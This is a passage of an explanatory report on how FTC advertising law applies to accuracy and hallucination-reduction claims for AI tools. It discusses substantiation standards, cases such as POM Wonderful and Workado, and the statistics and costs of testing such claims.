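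The FTC treats a reading of an advertisement as reasonable if a significant minority of reasonable consumers would share it. If an advertisement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. The seller in the example may have counted as hallucinations only statements that conflicted with a document supplied with the question, as Acurai did, but many buyers will take the word to mean any false statement. If the tool does not cut false statements by 80%, the seller cannot defend the claim by pointing to its own narrower definition.

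When an advertisement targets a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. It would judge a drug advertisement for doctors in light of what doctors know. A seller of legal tools could therefore assume that its readers know what a citator is, but perhaps not how retrieval fails. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, reports that many of the FTC's recent cases about exaggerated AI claims involved business customers, and that claims made to businesses must meet the same substantiation requirements as claims made to consumers.

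Materiality should seldom be disputed for these products. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and usually presumes the same about claims concerning a product's central characteristics. Accuracy is a central characteristic of a reliability tool, just as cooling on very hot days was for the air conditioners in one case, where an administrative judge called such cooling the product's "raison d'etre".

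### Why the evidence must come first

The FTC's 1984 Substantiation Statement added the requirement that a seller "possess and rely upon" a reasonable basis for every objective claim before publishing it. The FTC reasoned that an objective claim conveys both that the product does something and that the seller has grounds for saying so. If the seller has no grounds, the second message is false whether or not the product works. Buyers would also rely less on the claim if they knew the seller had nothing to support it.

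The rule dates from a 1972 FTC decision involving the drug company Pfizer. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a 1973 note in the *Duke Law Journal*, quotes the FTC's warning that an unsupported claim would break the law "[w]hether or not the claim [was] true". This makes sense because the seller can test its product before making promises about it, while most buyers cannot. If the law banned only false claims, a seller could guess, and the FTC would have to find out whether the guess was right.

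Suppose the prompt seller publishes its 80% figure in January without testing anything, and in June a university measures a cut of 82%. The January advertisement was still unlawful. The FTC may consider the June result when it decides whether to bring a case or how broad an order to impose. It may also use later evidence to interpret a test the seller already had, but it will not accept later evidence in place of a missing test. In practice, the seller runs little risk of a federal case, because the FTC wrote that a complaint is "often inappropriate" once evidence has proved the claim true.

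The reverse situation is more dangerous and, with AI tools, probably more common. A seller may run a good test in January, and the developer may then replace the underlying model in April. The seller still promises 80% to new visitors on its web page, but nobody can buy the combination of tool and model that was tested. Fleischaker advises that present-tense claims need "present-tense substantiation".

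The FTC can also allege that a claim is false, not just unsupported. In that case, it doesn't matter whether the evidence dates from before or after the ad ran.

### How much evidence is reasonable?

The amount of proof a seller needs depends on six considerations, which lawyers call the Pfizer factors. The FTC weighs them together without a formula, so a seller cannot calculate the exact amount in advance.

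The evidence a seller needs depends partly on the type of claim. The FTC's *Advertising Substantiation Principles*, a set of training slides, contrast a laptop that comes in four colours with one that downloads web pages 57% faster. Anyone can confirm the colours by looking, but the speed claim needs a measured comparison, as does a claim that a tool "cuts hallucinations by 80%". A seller who wrote that its prompt "asks the chatbot to flag uncertain statements" would need to show only that the prompt contains such an instruction.

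How well buyers can protect themselves depends on the product. In the Deception Statement, the FTC said it would think carefully before acting against sellers of cheap, frequently purchased goods that buyers can easily evaluate, because a seller who lies about those loses repeat business. A $10 prompt is cheap but hard to evaluate. People usually ask a chatbot questions whose answers they do not know, so they cannot tell whether the prompt has prevented an error.

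The *consequences of a false claim* depend on the use, since a wrong film recommendation wastes an evening but a wrong drug dose could injure someone. A false promise of reliability does more damage if it persuades users to stop checking. For health and safety claims, the FTC asks for "competent and reliable scientific evidence", which means tests or other research done objectively by qualified people using methods their profession accepts. The seller in the example would therefore need stronger evidence to advertise the same prompt to hospitals than to film fans.

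The *benefits of a truthful claim* can justify a lighter burden of proof. If the prompt works, people gain by hearing about it. Requiring years of research would keep that information from them, and the underlying model would probably be obsolete before the research ended. This is a good reason to accept a quick test, but not to let the seller advertise without testing.

The *cost of developing evidence* mostly counts against sellers of prompts, because a basic test is cheap. The seller could put 500 questions to the model with and without the prompt and pay someone to grade the 1,000 answers, which would take about 83 hours at five minutes each. That is a real expense for a developer with 22 users, but far less than the cost of a clinical trial.

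Finally, the FTC asks *how much evidence experts in the field would consider reasonable*. The Stanford and Vals AI tests of legal tools offer some guidance, though an expert might accept something simpler for a $10 prompt. An expert is very unlikely to accept a seller's impressions from using its own product, which were the only evidence offered with the Mythos protocol. In its slides, the FTC also rules out customer anecdotes, magazine articles and a low rate of returns as scientific evidence.

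### Claims that mention proof

A seller that claims to have proof must have that proof. In the leading modern decision, *POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC*, a case about pomegranate juice, Judge Srinivasan (2015) distinguished an efficacy claim, that a product works, from an establishment claim, that science has shown it works. An efficacy claim needs a reasonable basis under the Pfizer factors. The standard for an establishment claim depends on its wording. If the advertisement names a specific kind of evidence, the seller must have that evidence. If it uses a general phrase such as "medically proven", the seller must have enough evidence to satisfy the relevant scientific community.

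POM advertised a "30% decrease in arterial plaque" based on a study in which ten patients drank its juice for a year and nine did not. Two larger trials, with 73 and 289 patients, then found no significant difference in artery thickness between juice and placebo, but POM kept advertising the 30% figure without mentioning them. It also promoted an erectile dysfunction study by citing a result on a one-question measure that came close to statistical significance. It left out the result from the study's validated questionnaire, which showed no significant benefit.

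The court upheld the FTC's finding that the advertisements were deceptive and rejected POM's argument that the First Amendment protected them. The FTC had ordered POM to obtain at least two randomised trials before making any future claim about disease, but the court reduced this to one.

An AI seller could easily make POM's mistake by testing a prompt on five public benchmarks, finding a large improvement on one and advertising only that result. The advertised figures would be accurate, but the seller would know that its evidence did not support a general claim of improvement.

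A seller can mention a test without making an establishment claim, for example by describing the study in enough detail for readers to judge it themselves. AI Seer came fairly close to doing this when it published the counts behind its 98% score. POM's advertisements, by contrast, cited medical journals and tens of millions of dollars of research, which suggested that the question was settled.

"Independently verified" has features of both kinds of establishment claim. It specifies who did the checking, so the seller needs verification by someone outside the company, not an internal test, however good. A reviewer with a financial stake in the product would probably not count as independent in the ordinary sense. The phrase does not specify how the reviewer tested the tool, which leaves readers to assume a method that people in the field would accept.

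The verification must also cover the claim that readers will think it covers. If an outside firm checked only that the prompt stores customers' data securely, the seller could truthfully write "security independently verified", but it could not put "independently verified" alone next to "80%". Having a reviewer confirm the arithmetic in the seller's own results would not be enough either, since most readers would assume that someone had tested the product.

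### Praise and "up to"

Puffery is praise so vague or exaggerated that ordinary buyers do not take it as fact. In the Pfizer decision, the FTC described it as advertising for which neither the agency nor the consumer "would expect documentation". "The most trustworthy AI" might qualify if it appeared alone on a poster, since trustworthiness has no unit of measurement. LexisNexis similarly changed "Hallucination-Free" to "Trustworthy" in the title of its post, replacing a claim that one invented citation could disprove with one that is much harder to test.

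Context can turn praise into a factual claim. A seller of television antennas argued that "electronic miracle" was puffery, but the FTC disagreed because the phrase gave added credence to the seller's other exaggerated claims. When the prompt seller puts "the most trustworthy AI" next to a percentage and a claim of verification, a reasonable reader could conclude that the product makes fewer errors than its competitors. The seller would then need a comparison with those competitors, which a test of one chatbot with and without the prompt does not provide. CyberScoop reported that Workado similarly combined praise with a figure, calling its tool for detecting AI-written text "one of the most trusted" and claiming 98% accuracy.

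Many sellers would try to protect themselves by writing "cuts hallucinations by up to 80%", but the legal effect of "up to" is unclear. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, counted at least three inconsistent standards in the FTC's record. For decades, the FTC accepted an "up to" claim if an "appreciable number" of consumers could achieve the maximum. In February 2012, in settlements with five window companies, it required evidence that "all or almost all" consumers were likely to achieve it. A few months later, it said consumers must be likely to achieve the maximum under normal circumstances. Ferguson was unsure whether a 2024 order requiring "typical" results set yet another standard.

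The choice of standard could decide a case. Suppose 12 of the prompt seller's 100 customers see an 80% cut and most see about 35%. The seller might satisfy the old standard, because 12% is arguably an appreciable number, but it would fail all the later ones. Ferguson, who has since become the FTC's chairman, declined to say which standard is right.

He did point out that the meaning of "up to" depends on context. A truck that can "tow up to 12,000 pounds" should manage that weight every time, whereas a shopper who "can save up to $500" may save much less. Amazon's "up to 99% verification accuracy" could mean either a level the checker reliably reaches or its best result under favourable conditions.

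Some evidence suggests that buyers expect the maximum. In 2012 the FTC published a study of a window advertisement that promised savings of "up to 47%" on energy costs. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2012) reported that 25% to 30% of participants thought all or almost all users would save the full amount. When the advertisement also disclosed the average saving, 13% to 22% still thought so. The study tested windows, not software, but those shares are large enough to count as a significant minority. A seller who knows the typical result would be safer advertising that.

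### Why fine print seldom helps

The FTC says that accurate text "may not remedy a false headline", because reasonable people may read only the headline. In a case against Litton Industries, the headline described a survey of technicians, and the fine print revealed that it covered only agencies that Litton had authorised. The FTC held that this was not enough, though in the same case it accepted fine print for a qualification of limited relevance. In another case, a contest advertiser escaped liability because nobody could enter without reading the text that corrected the headline. Whether a correction is enough depends on how likely buyers are to see and understand it, and on how much of the headline it takes back.

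A disclaimer such as "Results may vary. AI can make mistakes" would give the prompt seller almost no legal protection. Buyers already assume that a tool which removes 80% of errors leaves the other 20%. They would not learn from the disclaimer that the test was narrow or that the chatbot now declines half of all questions. In the POM case, the judge upheld a similar FTC finding that words such as "promising" and "preliminary" gave the studies "a positive spin" and did not limit the claim. A plain statement that the evidence was inconclusive might have limited it.

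An effective qualification belongs in the claim itself. The prompt seller could write: "In our March test on 500 questions about supplied documents, unsupported statements fell by 80%. The chatbot also declined half the questions." This advertisement is much weaker, which suggests that the original owed much of its appeal to leaving these details out.

Sellers need to take particular care with qualifications about who or what they counted. The FTC's slides include a Gerber advertisement with a note that 88% of pediatricians *who recommend baby food* recommend Gerber. The figure excludes doctors who recommend no baby food. UnlikelyAI's "99%+ accuracy on definitive answers" is similarly limited to definitive answers, but the company states that limit in the claim itself.

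LexisNexis's original 2024 post is a harder case because its text promised much less than its title. Lawyers read carefully for a living, and the post stated the limit in ordinary text, not a footnote. But many lawyers would have seen only the title, in a search result or newsletter. The FTC rejected a comparable defence from the makers of Listerine, who had stated that the product did not absolutely prevent colds and then promised fewer of them. A misleading first contact can also break the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. A money-back guarantee is no defence, though the FTC may consider one when deciding whether to sue.

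### Suppliers who write the sales pitch

Many reliability tools are sold through resellers, some of which put their own brand on the product. A reseller is responsible for what it tells customers. Under a doctrine called "means and instrumentalities", the supplier may also be responsible if it gave the reseller the means to deceive customers.

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* describes three situations in which the doctrine may apply: a supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material that they use on the public, supplies a product that is deceptive by nature, or supplies a product when it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to break Section 5. The order, which the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) dates to 22 December 2025, withdrew an earlier settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing service could generate product reviews. The FTC had accused Rytr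 of giving users the means to post fake reviews, but it now found that the service had legitimate uses and that the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew of any deception. Ferguson had argued in dissent that makers of pencils and word processors would be equally liable under the original theory.

The FTC revived the doctrine within months, in a narrower form, in its 2026 complaint *In the Matter of MindSift LLC*. MindSift supplied a marketing service called "Active Listening" to Cox Media Group, which resold it to small businesses. The service supposedly used AI to find customers from conversations that their phones and other devices picked up. According to the complaint, it used no voice data and consisted of email lists bought from data brokers. MindSift had written sales language for Cox, including the question "Where do you want us to listen?", and had ghost-written replies to sceptical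 customers. The FTC charged Cox with deceiving its customers, and charged MindSift with making false statements of its own and supplying Cox with misleading ones.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thought this was the first such charge since the Rytr reversal. Keys (2026) reported in August that the Cox settlement was final (*FTC finalizes settlement with Cox Media over AI-based advertising product*). Because the companies settled, no court ruled on the FTC's theory, but it is consistent with the older decisions that the agency cited in the Rytr order.

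Suppose a web-design agency resells the invented prompt layer under its own name. The maker sends a sales sheet with the 80% claim and a scripted answer for customers who ask about evidence. If the claim is unsupported, the agency is liable for repeating it and the maker for writing the sheet. If the maker instead supplied only the software and an honest test report, and the agency made up the 80% figure, the maker would probably not be liable unless it knew, or had reason to know, what the agency was telling customers. The developer of the underlying model is even further removed from the claim. Providing a general-purpose model with many legitimate uses looks much more like Rytr's position than MindSift's.

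### Who holds the proof for a borrowed figure?

Sellers often take an accuracy figure from the developer of the underlying model, but they still need their own reasonable basis for it because they are making the claim. FTC staff wrote in 2023 guidance on AI that if a product fails, "you can't just blame a third-party developer of the technology" (quoted in Arnold & Porter, 2023). A seller also cannot excuse itself by saying that the technology is a black box it did not know how to test.

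The FTC alleged that Workado "did not build, train, or fine tune" the model behind its detector. Norwegian students had made the model for an undergraduate thesis and trained it to recognise machine-written academic text, but Workado sold it for general use. The FTC later prohibited the company from making accuracy claims without competent and reliable evidence.

A seller need not repeat every test the developer has run. The Substantiation Statement requires the seller to have evidence and rely on it, not to have produced it. A developer's full report, with the questions, the grading method and the model version, could therefore form part of a reasonable basis. A percentage copied from a launch announcement is much weaker evidence, and the FTC's slides exclude a manufacturer's sales materials from scientific evidence. Adding "according to the developer" identifies the source, but readers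 may still assume that the figure applies to the product they are buying.

A developer's benchmark score usually does not show what a seller's tool adds, because the developer tested the model without the tool. The score might support "built on a model that scored 90% on this test", if the seller uses the same version of the model. Crediting the tool with the model's performance could produce a large error. For example, on OpenAI's factual questions, a seller that compared the older o4-mini alone with the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini plus the seller's prompt could advertise a cut in wrong answers of about 65%, even if the prompt did nothing.

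## What evidence would prove a stated accuracy figure?

An accuracy figure describes the result of one test, and it means little to a buyer who doesn't know how the seller counted. An example is the prompt that turned 75 right answers, 20 wrong ones and five refusals into 46 right, four wrong and 50 refusals. The seller could correctly report that accuracy rose from 79% to 92%, leaving out the refusals, or that it fell from 75% to 46%, counting all 100 questions.

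### What a percentage leaves open

The unit of counting can change a figure just as much. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), doctors checked notes that GPT-4 had written from transcripts of medical consultations. They marked 191 of 12,999 sentences, or 1.47%, as unsupported by the transcript. The average note had 29 sentences, so if the errors had fallen at random, about 35% of the notes would have contained at least one. The true share was probably lower, because one poor set-up produced 54 of the errors in only 25 notes. A seller could advertise the 1.47%, but a doctor who signs whole notes needs the rate per note. *Application of Large Language Models in Complex Clinical Cases* reports a comparable rate, the share of cases with at least one hallucinated item.

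Sellers also choose what to count as an error. *Prompt Architecture as a High-Impact Design Factor in Expert-Rated Clinical Documentation Quality* sorted 1,190 phrases from AI-written rehabilitation reports and classed 9.0% as hallucinations and another 19.7% as "deductions". The error rate is 9% or nearly 29%, depending on whether deductions count. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, a study of calls about heart-attack patients, a model inferred a brain disorder from a patient's confusion and history of liver disease, both mentioned in the call. Raters labelled such inferences hallucinations because nobody had stated them, but did not report them as inaccurate.

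A hallucination rate also doesn't count omissions. The doctors in Asgari and colleagues' study found that the notes had left out 3.45% of the transcript sentences, and that 286 of those 1,712 omissions could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment. The rate doesn't count statements that are true but misleading either. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* that logic-based checkers are bound to miss such statements. If an airline refunds every cancelled flight, the answer "some cancelled flights qualify for a refund" follows logically from the policy, but most passengers would conclude that others do not qualify.

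An accuracy figure also depends on which questions were tested. According to ExecutiveGov, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates "benchmark accuracy", the score on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", the expected score on the wider population of similar questions. Acurai's 100% was a benchmark accuracy. A customer who wants to know how a tool will handle next month's questions needs the generalized figure, which always has a margin of error because a test can include only some of the questions people might ask.

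### How many answers must a seller check?

Suppose a tool makes a severe error in a share *p* of cases. The chance that *n* cases, drawn at random, contain no severe error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *p*, the seller needs a clean run so long that it would happen no more than 5% of the time if the rate were *p* or worse. For small *p*, this gives

*n* ≥ −ln(0.05) / *p* ≈ 3 / *p*.

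Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces Technologies, which sells AI documentation tools to hospitals, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000, a figure the company stands by. Supporting such a claim takes about 300,000 independently checked cases with no severe errors. The same arithmetic applies to software testing. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) estimates that certifying an extremely reliable program takes roughly three billion runs, even if every run succeeds.

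A single error makes the test much longer. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies software trained by trial and error to control machines, requires about 45 runs without a failure to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence, and more if one run fails. The rounded numbers for 95% confidence are as follows.

| Claimed rate of severe errors | Cases needed if no error turns up | If one turns up | If two turn up |
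|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 475 | 630 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,750 | 6,300 |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 475,000 | 630,000 |

The seller has to choose the number of cases in advance. If it keeps adding cases and stops when the result looks good, the 95% no longer holds. Some statistical bounds remain valid however often the tester looks at the results, and according to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* they require only a modestly larger sample.

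Ordinary marketing claims need far fewer cases. If a chatbot gets 100 of 500 questions wrong alone and 20 wrong with a prompt layer, the measured reduction in errors is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 68% to 87%. With only 50 questions, a drop from ten wrong answers to two is still an 80% reduction, but the interval widens to about 13% to 95%, so the seller could claim little more than that the prompt layer probably helps. AI Seer's 88 correct classifications out of 90 are consistent with a true accuracy of about 92% to almost 100%.

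The formula assumes that the seller draws its cases at random from the tool's actual use. This matters because language models' errors cluster. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave three small models thousands of variants of school arithmetic problems, changing only the names and numbers. In a problem on juggling balls, about 82% of one model's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. A test that happened to leave out 2/7 would have made the model look several times more reliable than it was. Similarly, 300,000 sentences from 10,000 notes are not 300,000 independent cases, because one misheard drug name can cause errors in several sentences in a row.

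Clustering can also reduce the number of model runs a test needs. Kim and colleagues built a method that learns where a model tends to fail, tests it mostly there, and then corrects the result for the uneven sampling. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer runs than random testing for an equally precise estimate. But the test used arithmetic problems, which software can check automatically. No program can do this for a summary of a patient's records, where the main cost is human checking.

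### What does human checking cost?

In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians took a median of 7 minutes 8 seconds to read and take in one simulated patient record. At that pace, reading alone would take one clinician about 35,700 hours for 300,000 records, or about 20 years of full-time work. At an assumed $100 an hour, that would cost $3.6 million, and adding a second reviewer would double the cost.

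Detailed checking takes much longer. Clinical Trials Arena reported on a study in which trained clinicians needed an average of 92 minutes to label one AI-written summary. At that rate, labeling 300,000 summaries would take 460,000 hours and cost $46 million. Mendel, one of the study's two partners, sells a system that detects hallucinations automatically, so it had an interest in showing that manual checking is slow. Actual manual evaluations seem to have been far smaller. Asgari and colleagues recruited 50 doctors to check 450 notes and believed this was the largest manual evaluation of AI-written clinical notes to date. They called human checking of large amounts of data "expensive and unsustainable" and suggested that AI models check the notes first and clinicians then inspect a sample.

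A seller whose tool is already in hospitals could instead count the corrections that doctors make before signing. That would cost little, but busy doctors will overlook some errors, and the notes containing them will be counted as clean. If doctors notice only 80% of severe errors, 300,000 apparently clean cases support a severe error rate below one in 80,000. The seller would need 375,000 such cases to claim a rate below one in 100,000.

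Reviewers also disagree. In the rehabilitation study, two experts' quality ratings had an agreement score of 0.354, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. *Three Ambient Listening Systems in Simulated Dutch-Language Multispeaker and Multidialect Clinical Encounters* reported much higher agreement among eight raters of AI-written notes, at 0.83 overall and 0.86 on correctness alone. The two studies used different statistics, so their scores can't be compared exactly, but the Dutch result shows that clinicians can apply a common standard. At an error rate of one in 100,000, though, even rare mistakes by reviewers matter a great deal. Reviewers who wrongly flag one clean case in 1,000 would raise about 300 false alarms in a sample of 300,000, and someone more senior would have to settle each one.

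A seller could in principle prove a claim of one severe error in 100,000, but the proof would cost millions of dollars. An honest claim that costs less to prove has to be weaker. For example, the seller could say that its reviewers found no severe error in 3,000 randomly chosen notes, which supports a rate below one in 1,000.

### One checker, several scores

A seller of an automatic checker can also describe the same performance with several different percentages. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong. A checker flags 90 of the wrong answers and mistakenly flags 45 of the 900 correct ones. It classifies 945 answers correctly, so its accuracy is 94.5%. It passes 865 answers, of which ten, or 1.2%, are wrong.

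Software that passed every answer without checking it would be 90% accurate on the same test, so the 94.5% is less impressive than it sounds. A buyer needs the other figures too.

| Measure | The checker | Passing everything | Passing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all verdicts | 94.5% | 90% | 10% |
| Wrong answers caught | 90% | 0% | 100% |
| Correct answers passed | 95% | 100% | 0% |
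| Passed answers that are correct | 98.8% | 90% | None passed |
| All answers, minus those wrongly passed | 99% | 90% | 100% |

A seller could truthfully advertise 90%, 94.5%, 95%, 98.8% or 99% for this checker. The most useful figure for a user who will act on whatever the checker passes is 98.8%, the share of passed answers that are correct. That share depends on how many of the original answers were wrong. If 400 of the 1,000 had been wrong and the checker had still caught 90% of them, about 93.4% of the passed answers would be correct.

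### What does Amazon's "99%" measure?

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) announced the company's logic-based checker on 6 August 2025 with the words "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". Read literally, this is the share of correct answers that the checker recognises as correct. It does not measure how many wrong answers the checker catches, since software that passed every answer would score 100%. But in the same sentence AWS also promises "provable assurance in detecting AI hallucinations", which concerns wrong answers.

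Other descriptions suggest different measures. The company's blog post for the same launch promised "up to 99% verification accuracy", which could mean accuracy over all verdicts. VentureBeat's *For regulated industries, AWS's neurosymbolic AI promises safe, explainable agent automation* reported that Amazon, when it first presented the product, had claimed to catch nearly 100% of hallucinations, which is the share of wrong answers caught. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (November 2025) repeated the August wording. The August and November announcements and the blog post do not name a test, a dataset or a definition of an error.

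The closest published evidence is *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Amazon staff and academic colleagues. Its first version appeared on 12 November 2025, three months after the launch. Another version with the same title, by An, Bayless and colleagues, names the product. The November date is not evidence of when Amazon ran its tests, and the company may well have other unpublished results.

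The researchers started from a public set of questions about policy documents, in which many answers are right only under stated conditions. They kept 377 correct answers and created or kept 186 that the checker should not approve, for example by removing a condition or changing a yes to a no. They ran all 563 answers through the checker three times, which gave 1,689 decisions. The checker withheld approval in 98.2% of the 558 decisions where it should have, approving only ten. But it approved correct answers in only 169 of 1,131 decisions, or 14.9%. Its overall accuracy was 42.4%, whereas approving every answer would have scored 67%.

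The paper's headline measure is "soundness", which is one minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals. Ten wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions give 99.4%. This measure corresponds to the last row of the table above, where a checker that passes nothing scores 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention and is incomplete on its own, and they report the 14.9% beside it.

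They also give a sensible reason for choosing it. A bank's chatbot that wrongly tells customers they qualify for a 0% loan does real damage, while an answer that the checker does not approve can go back to the model for revision or on to staff. In a separate test on six businesses' policies, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. A customer with enough staff to handle the rest might be very happy with such a checker, but one who expected it to approve 99% of correct answers would be disappointed.

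The test is limited evidence for a general accuracy figure. Even if all 1,689 decisions were independent, ten wrong approvals would be compatible with a true rate of about 1%, the most the claim allows, and three runs of the same item are not independent. The researchers made most of the wrong answers mechanically and acknowledge that real models may err in other ways. Their version of the dataset is not public, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. However, they used rules that no human had reviewed, and human review seems to help. After experts spent several hours working on an airline's refund policy, the checker approved 20 of 44 correct answers, up from 11, and none of 18 wrong ones, down from two. That gives a soundness of 100%, but by the same arithmetic, no errors in 18 cases is compatible with a wrong-approval rate of up to about 15%.

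In Amazon's published test, "over 99%" fits only the soundness measure, but the advertisement describes a different measure. The advertised figure could still be true, since it may come from another test. A buyer can reasonably ask the company which measure it means and ask to see the counts.

### When the underlying model changes

Even a well-supported figure applies only to the combination of tool and model that the seller tested. In Su and colleagues' experiments, the same instruction checker scored 94.8% on GPT-4.1, 82.0% on GPT-4o and 37.3% on the small GPT-4o-mini. The score, called F1, combines the share of the checker's approvals that are right with the share of compliant answers it approves. On GPT-4o-mini, the checker did worse than asking the model directly for a verdict, which scored 66.6%. The small model had often sorted requirements into the wrong category, which the researchers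 had not expected to be the bottleneck.

A claim can also become outdated when the model improves. Suppose that in January a chatbot gets 20 of 100 questions wrong on its own and four wrong with the seller's prompt, a cut of 80%. In April the developer releases a better model, which gets five wrong on its own and still gets four wrong with the prompt. The prompt now cuts errors by only 20%, so the old advertisement overstates its effect fourfold. Similarly, if a better model gets only ten answers wrong in the 1,000-answer example and the checker performs as before, the checker's accuracy is still about 95%, but passing every answer would now be 99% accurate.

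The seller's own changes can do as much damage. When Asgari and colleagues had the model extract a list of facts from the transcript before writing the note, a seemingly obvious improvement, major hallucinations in 25 notes rose to 25, from four with an earlier set-up. Another revision, which reduced them from four to one, removed a line telling the model that every decision was "life or death and must be 100% accurate". The researchers changed several other things in the prompt at the same time, so the result does not show that such lines are useless, but it does not support sellers who rely on them.

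A seller can limit the problem by using a dated version of the model, as Asgari and colleagues did, though developers eventually retire old versions. Otherwise it has to repeat its test after every change to the model, the prompt, the search system or the documents. Retesting takes much less work if the seller has kept the questions and the grading rules. AWS lets customers of its checker save their tests and rerun them whenever they update their rules. Until the seller has a new result, it can honestly report the old one only in the past tense, with the date and the model's name.

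### What a sound test contains

Researchers have not agreed on a standard test for accuracy claims. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments that closed in March 2026, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". The FTC's order against Workado requires competent and reliable evidence but leaves the method to experts. Still, the studies above agree on enough for a small seller, such as the seller of the $10 prompt, to design a decent test.

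The seller should first write down the sentence it hopes to advertise, because each word determines part of the test. "Cuts hallucinations by 80%" requires a definition of a hallucination, with examples of borderline cases such as deductions, and a rule for scoring refusals. The seller should also decide in advance how many questions to ask and which result would lead it to drop the claim.

The test questions should be drawn at random from what customers ask, with their permission, and not from the set the seller used while improving the prompt. The seller may have adjusted the prompt to suit that set, perhaps without noticing. Developers have the same problem on a larger scale when test questions leak into a model's training data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a voluntary government programme, announced in July 2026, that tests models on data their developers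 have not seen. NIST warned against reading too much into the early results because the first version covers only a few tasks.

The seller then puts every question to the same version of the same model twice, once with the prompt and once without, keeping all other settings unchanged. Asgari and colleagues likewise aimed to change only one thing at a time. Because a model can answer the same question differently on different days, the seller should also repeat a share of the questions. Princeton University researchers wrote in comments to NIST that accuracy is "necessary but insufficient" and that evaluators should treat reliability as a separate objective.

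Two people who know the subject should grade each answer without knowing whether the prompt was used, and a more experienced person should settle their disagreements. Asgari and colleagues had two doctors grade each sentence and a clinician with over 20 years' experience settle disagreements. The seller can plant known errors among the answers to measure how many the graders miss. If 500 questions are each answered with and without the prompt, and two graders spend five minutes on each answer, the grading takes about 167 hours.

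The report should give the counts of right, wrong and declined answers in both conditions, the range of uncertainty, the dates, the model version and the results of any other tests the seller ran. If the questions are confidential, an outside reviewer could inspect them and publish a sample.

Even a good general test doesn't show how a tool will perform on a particular hospital's or bank's own cases. In August, NIST (2026) published a draft on building evaluations for an organisation's own use and invited comments from procurement specialists as well as engineers. With 300 of its own past questions and a few days of an expert's time, a buyer can find out whether the tool's error rate on those questions is nearer 1% or 10%, which is more than it could learn from most advertised percentages.

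## How has the FTC treated claims about AI accuracy?

As of early December 2026, the FTC appears to have brought no public case against a tool sold as making another company's AI model more truthful. It has brought many cases about other AI claims, and DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts 13 between 2024 and May 2026 that involved AI washing, or overstating what a product's AI can do. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, August 2026) reviews the agency's main recent cases, none of which concerned a promise to reduce hallucinations. The FTC seldom announces an investigation before it sues, so one could be under way. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan) describes an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR, but the inquiry reportedly concerns the control of AI agents and the handling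 of consumer data.

The closest precedent is the FTC's case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Like a checker, the tool assessed finished text, and Workado advertised an accuracy figure for it even though others had built the underlying model.

### Workado's 98%

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold its AI detector mainly to marketers, students and other writers. Users pasted in a text, and the tool coloured each sentence red, orange or green according to how machine-written it seemed. The company offered a limited free version and, from September 2023, a $49 monthly subscription. Until June 2024, Workado claimed on its website that the detector was 98% or 98.3% accurate on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and that it had been trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

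The FTC's *Complaint* against Workado, however, says that the Norwegian students who made the model trained it only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. They then tested it on academic text, other text and a mixture of the two, and published all the results. According to the complaint, Workado took its 98.3% figure from the academic results and never tested the detector on marketing copy, which most of its customers submitted, or on text from the other AI programs it named.

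The students' figures for non-academic text were much lower. Their best accuracy on a mix of human and AI writing was 74.5%, and the model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. In its press release, the FTC called the 53.2% figure the detector's "accuracy rate" on general content, and an official said the product "did no better than a coin toss".

That description is too harsh. If half of the texts in the test were AI-written, and both percentages come from the same test, the model must have classified about 96% of the human texts correctly, while a coin toss would get only half of them right. The FTC confused the share of all verdicts that are right with the share of AI texts caught, much as sellers of checkers do.

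The lower figure, though, was more relevant to many of Workado's customers. Marketers used the tool to check whether others would recognise their copy as AI-written. Out of 100 AI-written texts, the detector would have passed about 47 as human-written, and marketers would have published them wrongly believing that others would think so too. A teacher checking an essay would have cared more about false accusations, where the detector seems to have done better, but still had no basis for expecting 98% accuracy.

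The FTC brought a single charge, alleging that Workado's 98% accuracy claim was false or misleading, or that the company lacked substantiation when it made the claim. Because a lack of substantiation was enough, the agency did not need to establish the detector's actual accuracy. Workado settled without admitting or denying the charge, so no court considered how the rule applies to an AI accuracy figure.

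### What Workado must do now

The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on 21 August 2025, bars Workado from making misleading or unsupported claims about how well its products detect AI content. The company must have competent and reliable evidence for a claim when it first makes it and each time it repeats it. That evidence must be sufficient in "quality, quantity, and timeliness" by the standards of the relevant field.

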